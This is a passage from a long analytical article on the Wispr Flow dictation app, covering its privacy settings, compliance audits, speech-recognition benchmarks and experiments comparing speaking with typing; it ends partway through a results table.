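Wispr acknowledges that researchers were already training recognizers on whole transcripts well before Canto. GRPO needs less computation than some earlier methods because it uses the group's average score instead of a second model that estimates the expected score. Independent research suggests that GRPO works for speech. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon, reports relative reductions in word error rate of up to 18.4%, which would turn 5% into about 4.1%.

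GRPO may also reduce the need for customers' recordings. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) examines training recognizers on computer-generated speech for fields such as banking, where privacy law makes real speech expensive to collect. The recognizers improved far more when trained on this speech with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Wispr, by contrast, has a large supply of real dictation from its users.

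### What Flow reads from the screen

Flow has no offline version and no setting that keeps audio on the device. Users have more control over the text sent with the audio. On Mac and Windows, a setting called Context Awareness controls this, and it is on by default. According to Wispr's *Context Awareness*, updated on 2 December 2026, Flow may send on-screen text, the contents of a conversation and the names of its participants, and, in programming apps, file and variable names.

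Flow doesn't read context in banking apps, browser address bars or standard password fields. On a Mac, however, it may read a website's custom password field if the field isn't marked as secure.

Even with Context Awareness off, Flow sends the app's name, usually the website's domain, the user's name and the words in the personal dictionary. It also reads the text next to the cursor to get capitalization and spacing right, but that text stays on the computer. Wispr advises people who handle legal, medical or regulated information to turn the setting off. Doing so makes Flow less accurate for them, because their work is full of unusual names and technical terms, which context helps with most.

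Wispr wrote in the 28 October version of *Context Awareness* that Flow "does not take screenshots". Five weeks later, the new version described an option that takes a screenshot during dictation and sends it to Wispr so that Flow can read names. The option is off by default and works only with Context Awareness on. According to the October version, the iPhone keyboard sends the text before and after the cursor with every dictation, and iPhone users cannot turn this off.

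Flow can also monitor the text box after pasting text. If the user changes "Lauren" to "Laurent", an optional feature adds the new spelling to the dictionary.

### Privacy Mode and the setting that replaced it

Until this summer, Flow had a setting called Privacy Mode. When it was on, Wispr deleted the audio and the transcript from its servers as soon as it had returned the text, and used neither for training. Privacy Mode was off by default, except for Enterprise customers. Wispr has since replaced it with a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Turning this setting off has the same effect that turning Privacy Mode on had.

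The table gives the settings as Wispr described them in early December, in *Context Awareness*, and in Wispr's *Security and privacy overview*.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the model for everyone | On for Free and Pro, off for Enterprise | When on, Wispr keeps dictated text and audio and may train on them. When off, it keeps only details such as timing, word counts and the app used. |
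| Dictation cloud storage | Varies | Records a preference, but doesn't currently change what Wispr stores. |
| Context Awareness | On for Mac and Windows | Sends relevant text from the app with each dictation. |
| Screen capture | Off | Sends a screenshot during dictation to help with names. |

The second row is surprising because in August Wispr's *Data Controls* described cloud storage as the setting that decides whether Wispr keeps transcripts and audio on its servers. If the December description is right, Wispr can still keep the dictations of someone who turned off cloud storage but left "Improve the model for everyone" on. To prevent this, they would need to turn off the first setting in the table.

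Wispr writes that all the recordings in its test of Canto came from users who had "opted in" to sharing. That wording is generous, because sharing is on by default for everyone outside Enterprise. Wispr shows new users the choice when they set up the app, but many people accept whatever a setup screen offers. When a user reports a bad transcript, it also goes to Wispr, which may keep it and train on it regardless of the sharing setting.

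Wispr's statements about the outside companies that process users' data have become less strict. Garg told SE Radio that Wispr hosts all its dictation models itself, but Wispr's *Enterprise privacy & security overview*, from mid-2026, describes sending some requests to other AI companies under agreements that forbid them to store anything. By November, Wispr was telling customers that these companies "generally" delete data within 30 days, and in December it added that the terms vary by company. Wispr may have loosened the wording because Notetaker has features that it can't offer under the stricter agreements. It has consistently said that none of the companies may train on its users' data.

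### What the audits establish

Wispr now has Type I and Type II SOC 2 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate. Businesses that buy software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. A Type I report covers whether the company had suitable safeguards on a particular date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks.

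None of these shows that Flow is secure in every respect. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown points out that a SOC 2 Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". It covers selected safeguards for a limited time. An auditor also doesn't decide whether a dictation app should read the user's screen.

Wispr had to restart its audits in 2026 because of a dispute about Delve, a startup that sold automated compliance. Wispr had obtained an earlier SOC 2 report through Delve, which promoted the work in a case study titled *How Wispr Closed Mercury and Superhuman with Delve's SOC 2*. An anonymous writer called DeepDelver then published a piece titled *Delve*, which accused the startup of giving clients fabricated evidence of meetings and tests that never took place, and of producing near-identical reports for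 auditors to sign. Delve disputed this and attributed the similarities to standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named Wispr among the clients that were leaving.

The accusations against Delve don't show that Wispr's security was poor. If they are true, though, customers who relied on the earlier report had no independent assurance that Wispr's security was good. Wispr may not have had that assurance either, because a weak report can leave a company unaware of its own security gaps, as *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* explains in the Journal of Accountancy.

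Wispr replied on 25 March 2026. Its *Timeline for New SOC 2 Audit* announced a new audit by A-LIGN and stated that Wispr had checked all its safeguards itself in the meantime. A-LIGN completed the Type I audit in April and found no significant problems. The Type II audit was still in progress mid-year and has since finished. This was a sensible response, and the new reports are much better evidence than the old one.

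No government agency certifies products under HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. Instead, a clinic that wants to dictate patient notes has to sign a contract with Wispr, called a business associate agreement, that makes Wispr legally responsible for protecting the information. Signing it locks the data-sharing setting off and restricts which outside AI companies can receive the text. It doesn't turn off Context Awareness, so a clinic that follows Wispr's advice to turn that off has to do so separately.

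The audits also leave out Notetaker, which Wispr launched after the periods they covered. Unlike dictations, which contain mainly the user's own words, meeting recordings also contain other people's. Wispr keeps the transcripts on its servers so that users can return to them.

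## Tests of transcription accuracy

When Wispr previewed Canto on 17 August 2026, it wrote that errors in the hardest conditions, such as background noise, wind, heavy accents or music, would fall from more than 30% of words to between 5% and 10%. It also claimed that 30 to 35% fewer dictations would need editing in everyday use.

### The August claims

The post doesn't describe the test behind either claim, including how many recordings Wispr used, who was speaking, how loud the noise was and which system got more than 30% of the words wrong. The Next Web takes the 30% to be Flow's error rate at the time, which is the natural reading of a post about improving Flow. If that is right, Flow was close to useless in those conditions. Superwhisper's *Speech to text benchmarks* (2026), a comparison by a competing dictation company, scores systems zero for accuracy once their word error rate reaches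 30%, because at about that point retyping a transcript is quicker than fixing it.

The numbers in the post are also inconsistent. A caption gives the improvement as "more than 4x", but going from 30% to 10% is a threefold improvement. To improve more than fourfold from 30%, Canto would have to get below 7.5%. Wispr was probably summarizing results from several kinds of recording, each with a different starting point.

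The claim about editing is a forecast, since Wispr wrote that it expected the reduction. A little arithmetic shows how demanding it is. Suppose, as in Kraning's calculation about 80-word messages, that mistakes fall at random. If p is the word error rate and n is the number of words in a dictation, then

share of dictations needing an edit ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n

The share of dictations that need an edit always falls by a smaller proportion than the error rate p does (unless the dictation is a single word), because a dictation that used to contain three mistakes may still contain one. For example, cutting the error rate from 4.6% to 3.2% removes 30% of the mistakes, but the share of 20-word dictations that need an edit falls by only about a fifth, from 61% to 48%. To reduce people's edits by 30 to 35%, Canto would have to remove well over a third of the mistakes in dictations of that length, unless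 the mistakes it removed were mostly the ones people bother to fix.

Wispr had a reason to promise better accuracy that month. Several users had complained of a dip in the quality of Flow's output over the preceding weeks, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Next Web. *Wispr Flow asked its haters what was wrong* (Vargas, 2026) reported on 29 July that more than 700 people had responded when the company asked critics what wasn't working. The first visible fix moved the bar that Flow shows on a computer screen, while the broader improvements in reliability were still unproven. Because these people were answering a request for complaints, their number doesn't show how common the problems were among Flow's users. The complaints about output quality also don't show whether the recognizer or the cleanup was at fault.

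### Canto's tests in September

Wispr released Canto on 17 September with a much fuller account of its testing. For the main test, it drew 10 hours of English dictation at random from different apps and uses of Flow. The recordings came from more than 2,300 speakers, an average of less than 16 seconds each, so no one voice could have much effect on the result. Wispr kept these speakers out of the training data and scored each model against transcripts written by people. Canto made fewer errors than the models Wispr tested from Google, OpenAI, AssemblyAI and Deepgram.

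This is a sensible way to test a dictation app because the recordings are the kind Flow has to handle. It also gives Canto an advantage, because Canto was trained on other Flow users' recordings, made with the same app and the same kinds of microphone, and its competitors were not. The result is good evidence that Canto suits Flow's users, but weaker evidence that it is a better recognizer in general.

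The results on public recordings fit that interpretation. Wispr tested the models on the English parts of three commonly used research collections: LibriSpeech, which comes from audiobooks, and FLEURS and Common Voice, in which people mostly read prepared sentences. Canto tied for first place on LibriSpeech but didn't lead on the other two. Wispr points out that reading aloud differs from dictation, in which people pause, change their minds and often say very little.

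Wispr also assembled a three-hour challenge set from recordings likely to cause transcription errors. Some had nearby voices, music, traffic or wind in the background. In others the speaker whispered or was far from the microphone, and some contained only one or two words. Canto came second on the whole set, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that Wispr describes as too slow for live dictation. Canto came first among the models fast enough for it.

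Wispr then compared the models on three parts of the challenge set:

- On noisy recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate.
- On whispered or distant speech, Canto tied for the lowest.
- On dictations of one or two words, Canto again tied for the lowest, though every model did worst here.

It is hard to get a low error rate on very short dictations, partly because the recognizer has no surrounding words to use as context, and partly because one mistake in a two-word dictation is an error rate of 50%.

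The challenge set is the closest thing to a check on the August claim about hard conditions, but it tests something different. It includes whispering and very short dictations, which weren't on the August list, and Wispr doesn't mention heavy accents, which were. More importantly, Wispr compared Canto with other companies' models, not with the group of recognizers that Flow had used until then, so the results can't confirm that errors used to exceed 30% or establish the size of the improvement. Noise was the main subject of the August claim, and it is the only part of the challenge set on which Canto neither won nor tied.

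### Canto-2

Wispr began releasing a second model, Canto-2, on 24 November, about ten weeks after the first. Releasebot's *Wispr Flow Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, gives most of the results below. The English error rates come from TecStudio's *Wispr Flow lança modelo Canto-2 e reduz erros de ditado* (2026), a Brazilian news report.

| Wispr's test | Canto | Canto-2 |
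|---|---|---|
| Average word error rate, 14 languages | 9.9% | 6.3% |
| Word error rate, everyday English dictation | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Hardest names and terms recognized | 41% | 69% |

The improvement in English is small in absolute terms, from 32 mistakes per thousand words to 27. The average across 14 languages, including Spanish, French, Hindi and Mandarin, fell much further, from 99 to 63. Wispr reports that Canto-2 had the lowest average error rate of the models it tested. These results begin to fill a gap in the September tests, which were all in English. The announcement also states that Canto-2 keeps up when Hindi speakers switch to English mid-sentence, but it gives no error rate for mixed speech.

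Users will probably notice the improvement on names most. Canto-2 missed 31% of the hardest names and terms, compared with 59% for Canto. Even with 1,000 saved terms, it recognized 92% of the easier ones. A recognizer that relies too heavily on a user's personal dictionary will write saved words that nobody said. In Wispr's example, a user has a coworker called Carrie, and the model should write "Carrie signed off" but still write "carry this over" correctly. Wispr says Canto-2 didn't wrongly insert saved words any more often than Canto, but doesn't give the rate.

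Wispr describes Canto-2 as ten times the scale of Canto. As TecStudio notes, the company doesn't specify what it is measuring, which could be model size, the amount of training data or the computing power used in training.

### What competitors measured

Superwhisper has published the most detailed outside test of Flow. It ran speech models on eight collections of recordings and averaged the results, counting each collection equally. It called most of its competitors' models directly over the internet. Flow offered no such access, so Superwhisper turned off the app's cleanup, played the recordings to it, and read back what it typed. The last column of the table gives the share of unusual names and terms that each model got right on the two collections designed to test such words.

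| Model | Word error rate | Names and terms recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Superwhisper S1 Voice | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.5% | 91.0% |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 7.8% | 90.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 8.2% | 87.6% |
| Flow, cleanup off | 8.7% | 62.5% |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 10.1% | 83.3% |

Superwhisper's test deserves about as much trust as Wispr's own. Superwhisper chose the recordings, and its own model came first. But it explains its method, stores the output for every clip with the version of the code that produced it, and reports that its model lost to three others on names.

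Superwhisper's *Wispr Flow (raw)* (2026) doesn't measure Canto, because its accuracy runs date from 3 August, six weeks before Canto's release. The runs may also fall within the weeks when users were complaining about quality. If so, Flow's score could be worse than its usual performance. Superwhisper last updated the page on 3 September.

Flow's error rate varied enormously with the recordings:

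| Recordings | Flow's word error rate |
|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, harder half (audiobooks) | 3.5% |
| Common Voice, Australian English (read sentences) | 3.8% |
| Loquacious (long conversational recordings) | 7.2% |
| Sentences with names that sound like common words | 8.5% |
| Earnings calls | 8.6% |
| Meetings | 10.6% |
| Common Voice, unscripted English | 11.0% |
| Earnings calls, with company names supplied in advance | 16.2% |

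The last row is odd because supplying the names should have helped. The labels on the runs suggest that Superwhisper used a separate set of clips for that row, perhaps chosen because they are full of names. Without that row, Flow's average would be 7.6% instead of 8.7%. Flow did poorly on the unscripted Common Voice recordings, which are probably the most relevant because few people dictate earnings calls or four-way meetings into a text box.

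The weakness with names is harder to excuse, since Wispr advertises Flow's ability to get them right. Superwhisper also reports an F-score, which combines the share of names a model catches with the share of the names it writes that are correct. The usual formula for that score implies that about 98% of the listed names Flow wrote on the earnings calls were correct, though it caught only 64% of those spoken. On the sentences with sound-alike names, about 81% were correct and it caught 61%. Before Canto, then, Flow's main error was missing unusual names, although it sometimes wrote one where the speaker had used an ordinary word. Similarly, Wispr's November figures show that even Canto missed most of the hardest names. In normal use Flow can also look for names on the screen, but Superwhisper's recordings presumably came with no useful text for it to read.

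Other competitors have reported quite different numbers for the same app. Auri, which makes an iPhone keyboard, tested Flow in English on an iPhone 15 Pro in late August and reported a word error rate of 4.3%, against 1.1% for its own product. *Reviews Wispr Flow*, from a little-known review site, gives 3.7% with the cleanup on its light setting. Aqua Voice measures accuracy on technical terms instead. Its model Avalon gets 97.4% of them right on AISpeak-10, a test that Aqua wrote, but Aqua lists no result for Flow. Every company that has published a comparison of its own model with Flow has reported a better score for its own.

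The free dictation software on phones and computers, which Flow has to compete with, has improved too. Sacra's *Wispr Building In-House ASR* relays an earlier claim by Wispr that its error rate was 10%, compared with 27% for Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recognition model, and 47% for Apple's dictation. Apple has since given developers a new speech engine, SpeechAnalyzer. The app maker Inscribe tested it on 5,559 LibriSpeech recordings in July. Inscribe's *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026) reports error rates of 2.12% on the clean half and 4.56% on the harder half, compared with 9.02% and 16.25% for Apple's old engine.

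Superwhisper measured Flow's word error rate at 3.5% on the harder half of LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. That is about one fewer error per hundred words than Apple's free engine made. The two results come from separate tests by different companies, and the gap may be wider for mumbled or interrupted speech. Still, a comparison in which Apple gets nearly half the words wrong is probably out of date.

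### Independent leaderboards

Two well-known public rankings of transcription accuracy are run by organizations that don't sell dictation. One is the AA-WER Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company StepFun took first place on 22 September with a word error rate of 1.7%. The company's previous model had scored 4.7%. The index covers non-streaming models, which process a recording after it has finished, whereas Flow has to process speech as it arrives. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 was in second place on 3 September, before StepFun's release, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026).

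The other is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* that Cohere's Transcribe 2 had an average word error rate of 4.39% on the English tests in December. That put it third overall, behind two commercial models, and first among models that anyone can download and run.

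Wispr itself ran Canto-2 on Hugging Face's public multilingual test and calculated that the score would have put the model third on 9 November. It also reports that Canto-2 had the lowest Hindi error rate of any multilingual model on that test. But TecStudio found that Canto-2 was still missing from the official ranking on 25 November. Wispr's announcement of Canto-2 doesn't include a score from Artificial Analysis.

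An official listing would help Wispr's case more than another test of its own. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a public test, but when Superwhisper ran its test, the model was available only through the app.

### Why these figures don't form a ranking

It is tempting to put all the English results in order.

| Source of the figure | System | Word error rate | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
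| 24/7 Wall St. | StepAudio 3 ASR | 1.7% | Artificial Analysis's test set |
| TecStudio | Canto-2 | 2.7% | Real dictation from Flow users |
| TecStudio | Canto | 3.2% | Real dictation from Flow users |
| Auri | Flow before Canto | 4.3% | Auri's iPhone test |
| Faisal | Cohere Transcribe 2 | 4.39% | Open ASR Leaderboard's English sets |
| Superwhisper | Flow before Canto | 8.7% | Eight sets, including meetings |

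The choice of recordings can affect scores more than the choice of model. In Superwhisper's test, Flow's scores ranged from 3.5% to 16.2% with no change to the software. The table therefore doesn't show that Canto-2 beats Cohere's model, or that Canto cut Flow's errors from 8.7% to 3.2%.

The mix of languages also affects the average error rate. On FLEURS, Microsoft reports an average of 5.2% over sixty languages, and Mistral reports about 4% over ten for its Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2. Microsoft's sixty probably include many languages with little training data, so its model could make fewer errors in all ten of Mistral's languages and still have the higher average.

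Reported error rates for the same model can differ. VentureBeat reported an average error rate of 5.42% for the first version of Cohere's Transcribe, released in March. By December, Faisal was giving a rate of 6.26% for that version. The model itself is unlikely to have got worse, so the tests or the scoring probably changed.

Before a scoring program counts mistakes, it converts both transcripts to a common form, for example by removing capital letters and punctuation and by writing numbers the same way. This step is called text normalization. Suppose the correct transcript is "we'll pay twenty five dollars" and a recognizer writes "We'll pay $25". If the program doesn't normalize numbers, it counts one substitution and two deletions in five words, an error rate of 60%. Normalizing them reduces the error rate to zero.

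Normalization can also hide a serious mistake. In the gabapentin dictation that Garg cites, a program that spells out numbers would turn the faulty "903 times a day" into "nine hundred three times a day". Those are the words the doctor said, so the test would count no mistake. The doctor quoted by Wispr calculated that a patient who followed the transcript would take 90,300 milligrams a day, assuming 100-milligram tablets.

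The other large difference is that Superwhisper turned off cleanup so that removed filler words wouldn't count as mistakes. This is the right choice for comparing recognizers, but most Flow users never see a transcript without cleanup.

### Word error rate and zero edit rate

Suppose someone says, "Um, can you, uh, send Priya the, um, contract today?" Three of the ten words are fillers. One recognizer leaves out the fillers and gets everything else right. Another transcribes every filler but writes "Freya" for "Priya". Both transcripts then go through the same cleanup.

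| | First recognizer | Second recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the transcript | 3 deletions | 1 substitution |
| Word error rate | 30% | 10% |
| Text after cleanup | Can you send Priya the contract today? | Can you send Freya the contract today? |
| Edits needed | 0 | 1 |

The second recognizer's word error rate is a third of the first's, but its transcript is worse for the user because it names the wrong person and the mistake is easy to overlook. Some scoring programs delete fillers from both transcripts before counting errors. The first recognizer would then have an error rate of 0% and the second 14%, or one mistake in seven words.

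This is the argument for Wispr's preferred measure, the zero edit rate, which would count the first message as a success and the second as a failure. It also explains why Canto-2 may feel more accurate than its English error rate suggests. Names make up a small share of words, so nearly halving the misses on difficult names barely changes the error rate, but each name the model gets right can save an edit. Before Flow reached Android, Kraning praised the team for thinking about how people speak "rather than focusing on things like word error rates", according to The American Bazaar. Wispr's research announcements now lead with word error rates, probably because other companies recognize them.

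The zero edit rate depends on the user as well as the software. Someone who sends messages without rereading them makes no edits, however bad the text is. The rate could rise because Flow got worse at flagging uncertain words or because users trusted it more, even if the number of wrong names stayed the same.

Wispr has published one comparison that uses the measure. Wispr's *You've tried dictation. This is different*, a marketing page, gives these zero edit rates:

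| Tool | Zero edit rate |
|---|---|
| Flow | 90% |
| OpenAI | 71% |
| ElevenLabs | 63% |
| Siri | 52% |

The page names the source as the "Wispr Zero-Edit Rate Benchmark" but doesn't describe it. Wispr can record what its own users change after dictating but has no such record for Siri users, so the benchmark must define an edit in some other way, perhaps by having people or a language model judge whether each text is ready to send. The choice of judge and recordings could easily change the results by several points. The comparison also favors an app with a cleanup step if the other tools return plain transcripts, as built-in dictation does in the page's own example.

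The 90% is also difficult to reconcile with the error rates. If mistakes fall at random and a recognizer gets 3.2% of words wrong, as Canto does in everyday English, the chance of a perfect transcript drops to 90% after only about three words:

0.968^3 ≈ 0.91

The estimated chance that a 20-word message needs no edits is about 52%. The real figure would be higher, because mistakes cluster, the cleanup repairs some of them and others are too small to fix. Wispr may also be counting words instead of whole dictations, since its definition, the share of "everything you say" that needs no correction, could mean either. If 90% of dictations need no edits, most people could send their messages without checking them, but if the 90% refers to words, a typical 20-word message would still contain two words to fix. On the same page, Wispr promises only that the text is ready to send "a majority of the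 time".

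## Experiments comparing speaking with typing

In the post introducing Wispr's research lab, Ariya Rastrow wrote that people speak four to five times faster than they type, but gave no source. In the best-known experiment, students copying short phrases were about three times as fast speaking as typing, though the ratio depends heavily on how fast the person types. The advantage shrinks when people have to think of what to write. In an experiment that measured this, they finished a message only 1.4 times as fast by speaking.

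### When correcting took as long as typing

In 1999 Karat and colleagues compared three dictation programs with a keyboard and mouse. Participants copied passages from novels and composed replies to prompts. *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016) reports that Karat's participants entered 13.6 words per minute when copying by voice and 7.8 when composing by voice, compared with 32.5 with the keyboard.

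Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, summarizes research from 1999 in which people dictated at about 105 words per minute but averaged only 25 once they had corrected the text. At those speeds, a 100-word passage took 57 seconds to dictate and another 183 to correct. Someone typing at 33 words per minute, the average for copying in one study, would have finished it in 182 seconds.

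When users tried to correct a word by voice, the software sometimes misheard the command and added a second mistake. Larson and Mowatt wrote in *Speech error correction* (2003) that people still spent much more time correcting errors than dictating. Ruan and colleagues also cite a study in which seven of eight new users had given up dictation after six months.

### Three times faster on a phone

Ruan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a far better recognizer, Baidu's Deep Speech 2. Their 48 participants were university students, half of them native speakers of American English and half of Mandarin. Each student copied 50 short phrases by voice and 50 by keyboard on an iPhone 6 Plus, with autocorrect on for the keyboard. The English speakers averaged 153 words per minute by voice, including corrections, and 52 by keyboard, so voice was 2.9 times as fast. The Mandarin speakers averaged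 123 and 43, almost the same ratio.

When speaking, the students spent only 8.5% of their time on corrections, and they did most of this with the keyboard. Their finished English text had slightly more errors when they spoke (0.55%) than when they typed (0.35%).

The researchers wanted to know how well each method could work in ideal conditions, so they used a quiet room, a fast network and phrases without punctuation that averaged 28 characters. They started timing when the student began to speak, which left out the second or two that many students waited after turning on the microphone. A phrase that short takes only about two seconds to say, so including the wait could nearly double the time. The typing times also left out the wait before the first keystroke, so the 2.9 figure compares how fast people enter text once they start rather than how soon they finish.

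### How fast people type

The ratio depends on the typist as much as on the recognizer. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 168,000 volunteers copying sentences on computer keyboards averaged 52 words per minute. The fastest tenth typed more than 78, and the slowest tenth fewer than 26. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports that 37,370 phone users averaged 36 words per minute on nearly the same test.

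The students in the iPhone experiment typed as fast on a phone as the average volunteer did on a computer, so they were unusually quick. Their speaking speed of 153 words a minute is 4.2 times the average for phone typing, three times the average for computer typing, and less than twice the speed of the fastest tenth. Rastrow's "4-5x" is reasonable for an ordinary phone user. The average computer typist would have to dictate more than 200 words a minute to be four times faster than typing.

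Both sets of volunteers came from a website where people test and practice their typing, and their average age was about 24, so the general population probably types more slowly. *STAR* (2025) cites figures from the phone study showing that people aged 10 to 19 typed 39.6 words per minute and people in their fifties typed 26.3, so older phone users may have the most to gain from speaking.

### How many errors cancel the advantage

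A short calculation combines these speeds with the cost of mistakes. Suppose someone types t words per minute and speaks s words per minute, and each word the software gets wrong takes c seconds to fix. Typing a word takes 60/t seconds. Speaking a word takes 60/s seconds, plus an average of e × c seconds for corrections, where e is the share of words that are wrong. The two methods take equally long when

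60/t = 60/s + e × c

which gives a break-even error rate of

e = (60/t − 60/s) / c

If the error rate is higher than that, typing is faster. For example, suppose someone types 50 words per minute, speaks 150 words per minute and takes 6 seconds to correct each error. The two speeds are close to the averages above, but the 6 seconds is an assumption. Typing then takes 1.2 seconds per word and speaking takes 0.4, so the break-even error rate is (1.2 − 0.4) / 6, or about 13%.

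For 100 words, this person needs 120 seconds to type. Speaking takes 40 seconds plus corrections, which makes 70 seconds if 5% of the words are wrong and 220 seconds if 30% are. Keeping the speaking speed and the correction time the same, the result for other typists is:

| Illustrative typist | Typing speed (words per minute) | Time to type 100 words | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on a phone | 36 | 167 seconds | 21% |
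| Average on a computer | 50 | 120 seconds | 13% |
| Fast on a computer | 80 | 75 seconds | 6% |
| Very fast on a computer | 120 | 50 seconds | 2% |

Correction time matters just as much. Placing the cursor inside a word on a phone is fiddly, and if each fix takes 12 seconds instead of 6, the phone user's break-even rate halves to about 11%. A fast typist may also fix mistakes quickly. If each fix takes 3 seconds, the typist's break-even rate doubles to about 12%.

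At Wispr's 2.7% error rate for Canto-2, speaking would be faster than typing for everyone in the table except the very fast typist. The 8.7% that Superwhisper measured for an earlier version of Flow, with cleanup off, would make speaking slower for the fast typist too. At the 30% Wispr gave for the hardest conditions before Canto, typing would be faster for all four.

The formula leaves out the time spent finding mistakes. If checking 100 dictated words takes 20 seconds longer than checking 100 typed ones, the average computer typist's break-even rate drops from 13% to 10%. Users who don't check save that time but leave the mistakes in the message.

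### Composing is slower than copying

All the speeds in the calculation come from copying tasks. Researchers like these tasks because everyone enters the same text and any difference from it is an error. But people copying a sentence don't have to decide what to say and have no reason to rewrite it halfway through. Copying tasks also can't show whether a spoken instruction gets a better answer from an AI model than a typed one.

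*Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020) tested the same 28 people on composing and copying sentences. They used a Google Pixel 3 with Google's own keyboard and speech recognition. For the composing task, they saw three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and made up a believable sentence connecting them. On a later day, they copied sentences that they or other participants had composed. They did each task 20 times by typing and 20 times by speaking.

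| Average per sentence | Copying, typed | Copying, spoken | Composing, typed | Composing, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before starting | 1.2 s | 1.8 s | 5.3 s | 11.0 s |
| First text to last edit | 15.8 s | 5.7 s | 23.9 s | 8.2 s |
| Total time | 16.9 s | 9.3 s | 29.2 s | 20.8 s |
| Words per minute | 48 | 157 | 35 | 117 |

Speaking was more than three times as fast as typing in words per minute in both tasks. In total time, participants finished a copied sentence 1.8 times as fast by speaking and a composed one 1.4 times as fast. Most of the difference comes from planning. People can start typing with half an idea and work out the rest as they go, but participants said they had to think of the sentence before speaking. They took about 11 seconds to begin speaking and 5 to begin typing.

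The words-per-minute figures also overstate the speed of speech, because the researchers timed the input from when text appeared, and the recognizer took about 1.7 seconds to display the first words. Measured from when they began to speak, people took 9.9 seconds to enter a composed sentence, which is 2.4 times as fast as typing it.

Speaking saved 8.4 seconds on a composed sentence of about 12 words. This saving already accounts for the corrections people made, but two more six-second corrections per sentence would have erased it.

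Participants' preferences changed with the task too. Nearly all preferred speaking when they copied, but when they composed, 14 preferred typing and 12 preferred speaking. The researchers found no significant difference in mental demand, effort or frustration between composing by voice and by keyboard, whereas Kraning's description of typing as "a tax on thought" implies that composing on a keyboard should be more mentally demanding. Speaking was less demanding only physically. Several participants felt they had been more creative when typing.

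The experiment covers only single sentences. Ten of the participants had never dictated before, so practice might shorten the planning. There is little evidence on longer texts. Foley and colleagues describe an early study in which a hidden typist stood in for the speech recognizer, and people who composed two letters did no better by voice than by typing.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), an argumentative paper that reports no experiment, gives speeds of 19 to 40 words per minute for composing at a keyboard and 125 to 175 for speaking, which would make speech at least three times as fast. But it also includes the objection that people who compose quickly by voice must either plan the whole argument first or accept less revision. Testing this objection would take an experiment, still missing, that compares the writing of people who use speech and AI with that of expert typists.

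### Dictation that a language model rewrites

Newer experiments include the cleanup that makes Flow different from older dictation software. They show how people react when software changes their words, but they don't show whether cleanup makes speaking faster than typing, because they only compare one kind of dictation with another.

Liang, Al Madi and colleagues (2025), in *Desirable Unfamiliarity*, asked 20 university students to dictate social media posts of 250 to 300 words while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each student dictated five posts, and the screen displayed each one differently:

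- a raw transcript,
- a transcript that the software corrected every ten seconds,
- two corrected transcripts with the important words highlighted, each chosen by a different method, and
- a version that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rewrote at about 80% of the original length.

Whichever display they used, students spent only 7 to 11% of their speaking time in sustained reading of the text. They glanced at it more often, but mostly jumped from word to word, so people are unlikely to catch many mistakes while they talk. Sustained reading is also rare when people compose in writing, at 5.8% in an earlier study that the researchers cite.

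The students preferred the rewritten version and found it easier to read, although it contained words they hadn't said. Wispr expects its users to tolerate less rewriting than that, since it keeps Flow's cleaned-up text close to the length of the dictation.

Rewriting carries risks despite their preference for it. In the researchers' example, a speaker says, "I think our target audience is young adults", and the rewritten version begins, "The project is designed for young adults". The new sentence presents an opinion as fact, and it reads well enough that the change is easy to miss. The students had a separate stage for reviewing each post, with instructions to read carefully, but someone dictating a quick email might skip that step.

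*StepWrite* (El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps people with planning an email instead of wording it. The system asks the user one spoken question at a time about what the email should cover. A language model chooses each question based on the previous answers and then writes the draft. The researchers had 25 people compose an email and a reply using StepWrite, Microsoft Word's dictation and ChatGPT's voice mode, both while walking and while staying in one place with their hands occupied. StepWrite required less mental work and less revising than either alternative.

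The researchers tested their own system in the situation they had designed it for, so its lead over Word may be smaller at a desk, where people can see the text and type. Still, the result fits what Foley and colleagues found. If planning is what slows people down when they compose by voice, software that helps them plan could save more time than a more accurate transcript. Flow's cleanup doesn't help with planning because it starts after the user has worked out what to say.

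### Spoken and typed instructions to AI models

Kraning's argument is mainly about telling AI models what to do, where the quality of the result can matter more than saving a few seconds of typing. In *Say What?*, Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues (2026) studied 919 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students saw examples of what a short program should do and had to describe it well enough for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the code. They could type the description or speak it. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the speech, and students could edit the transcript before sending it.

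The table gives the share of students whose first attempt produced working code.

| Problem | Typed | Spoken, then edited | Spoken, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the negative numbers | 52% | 38% | 35% |
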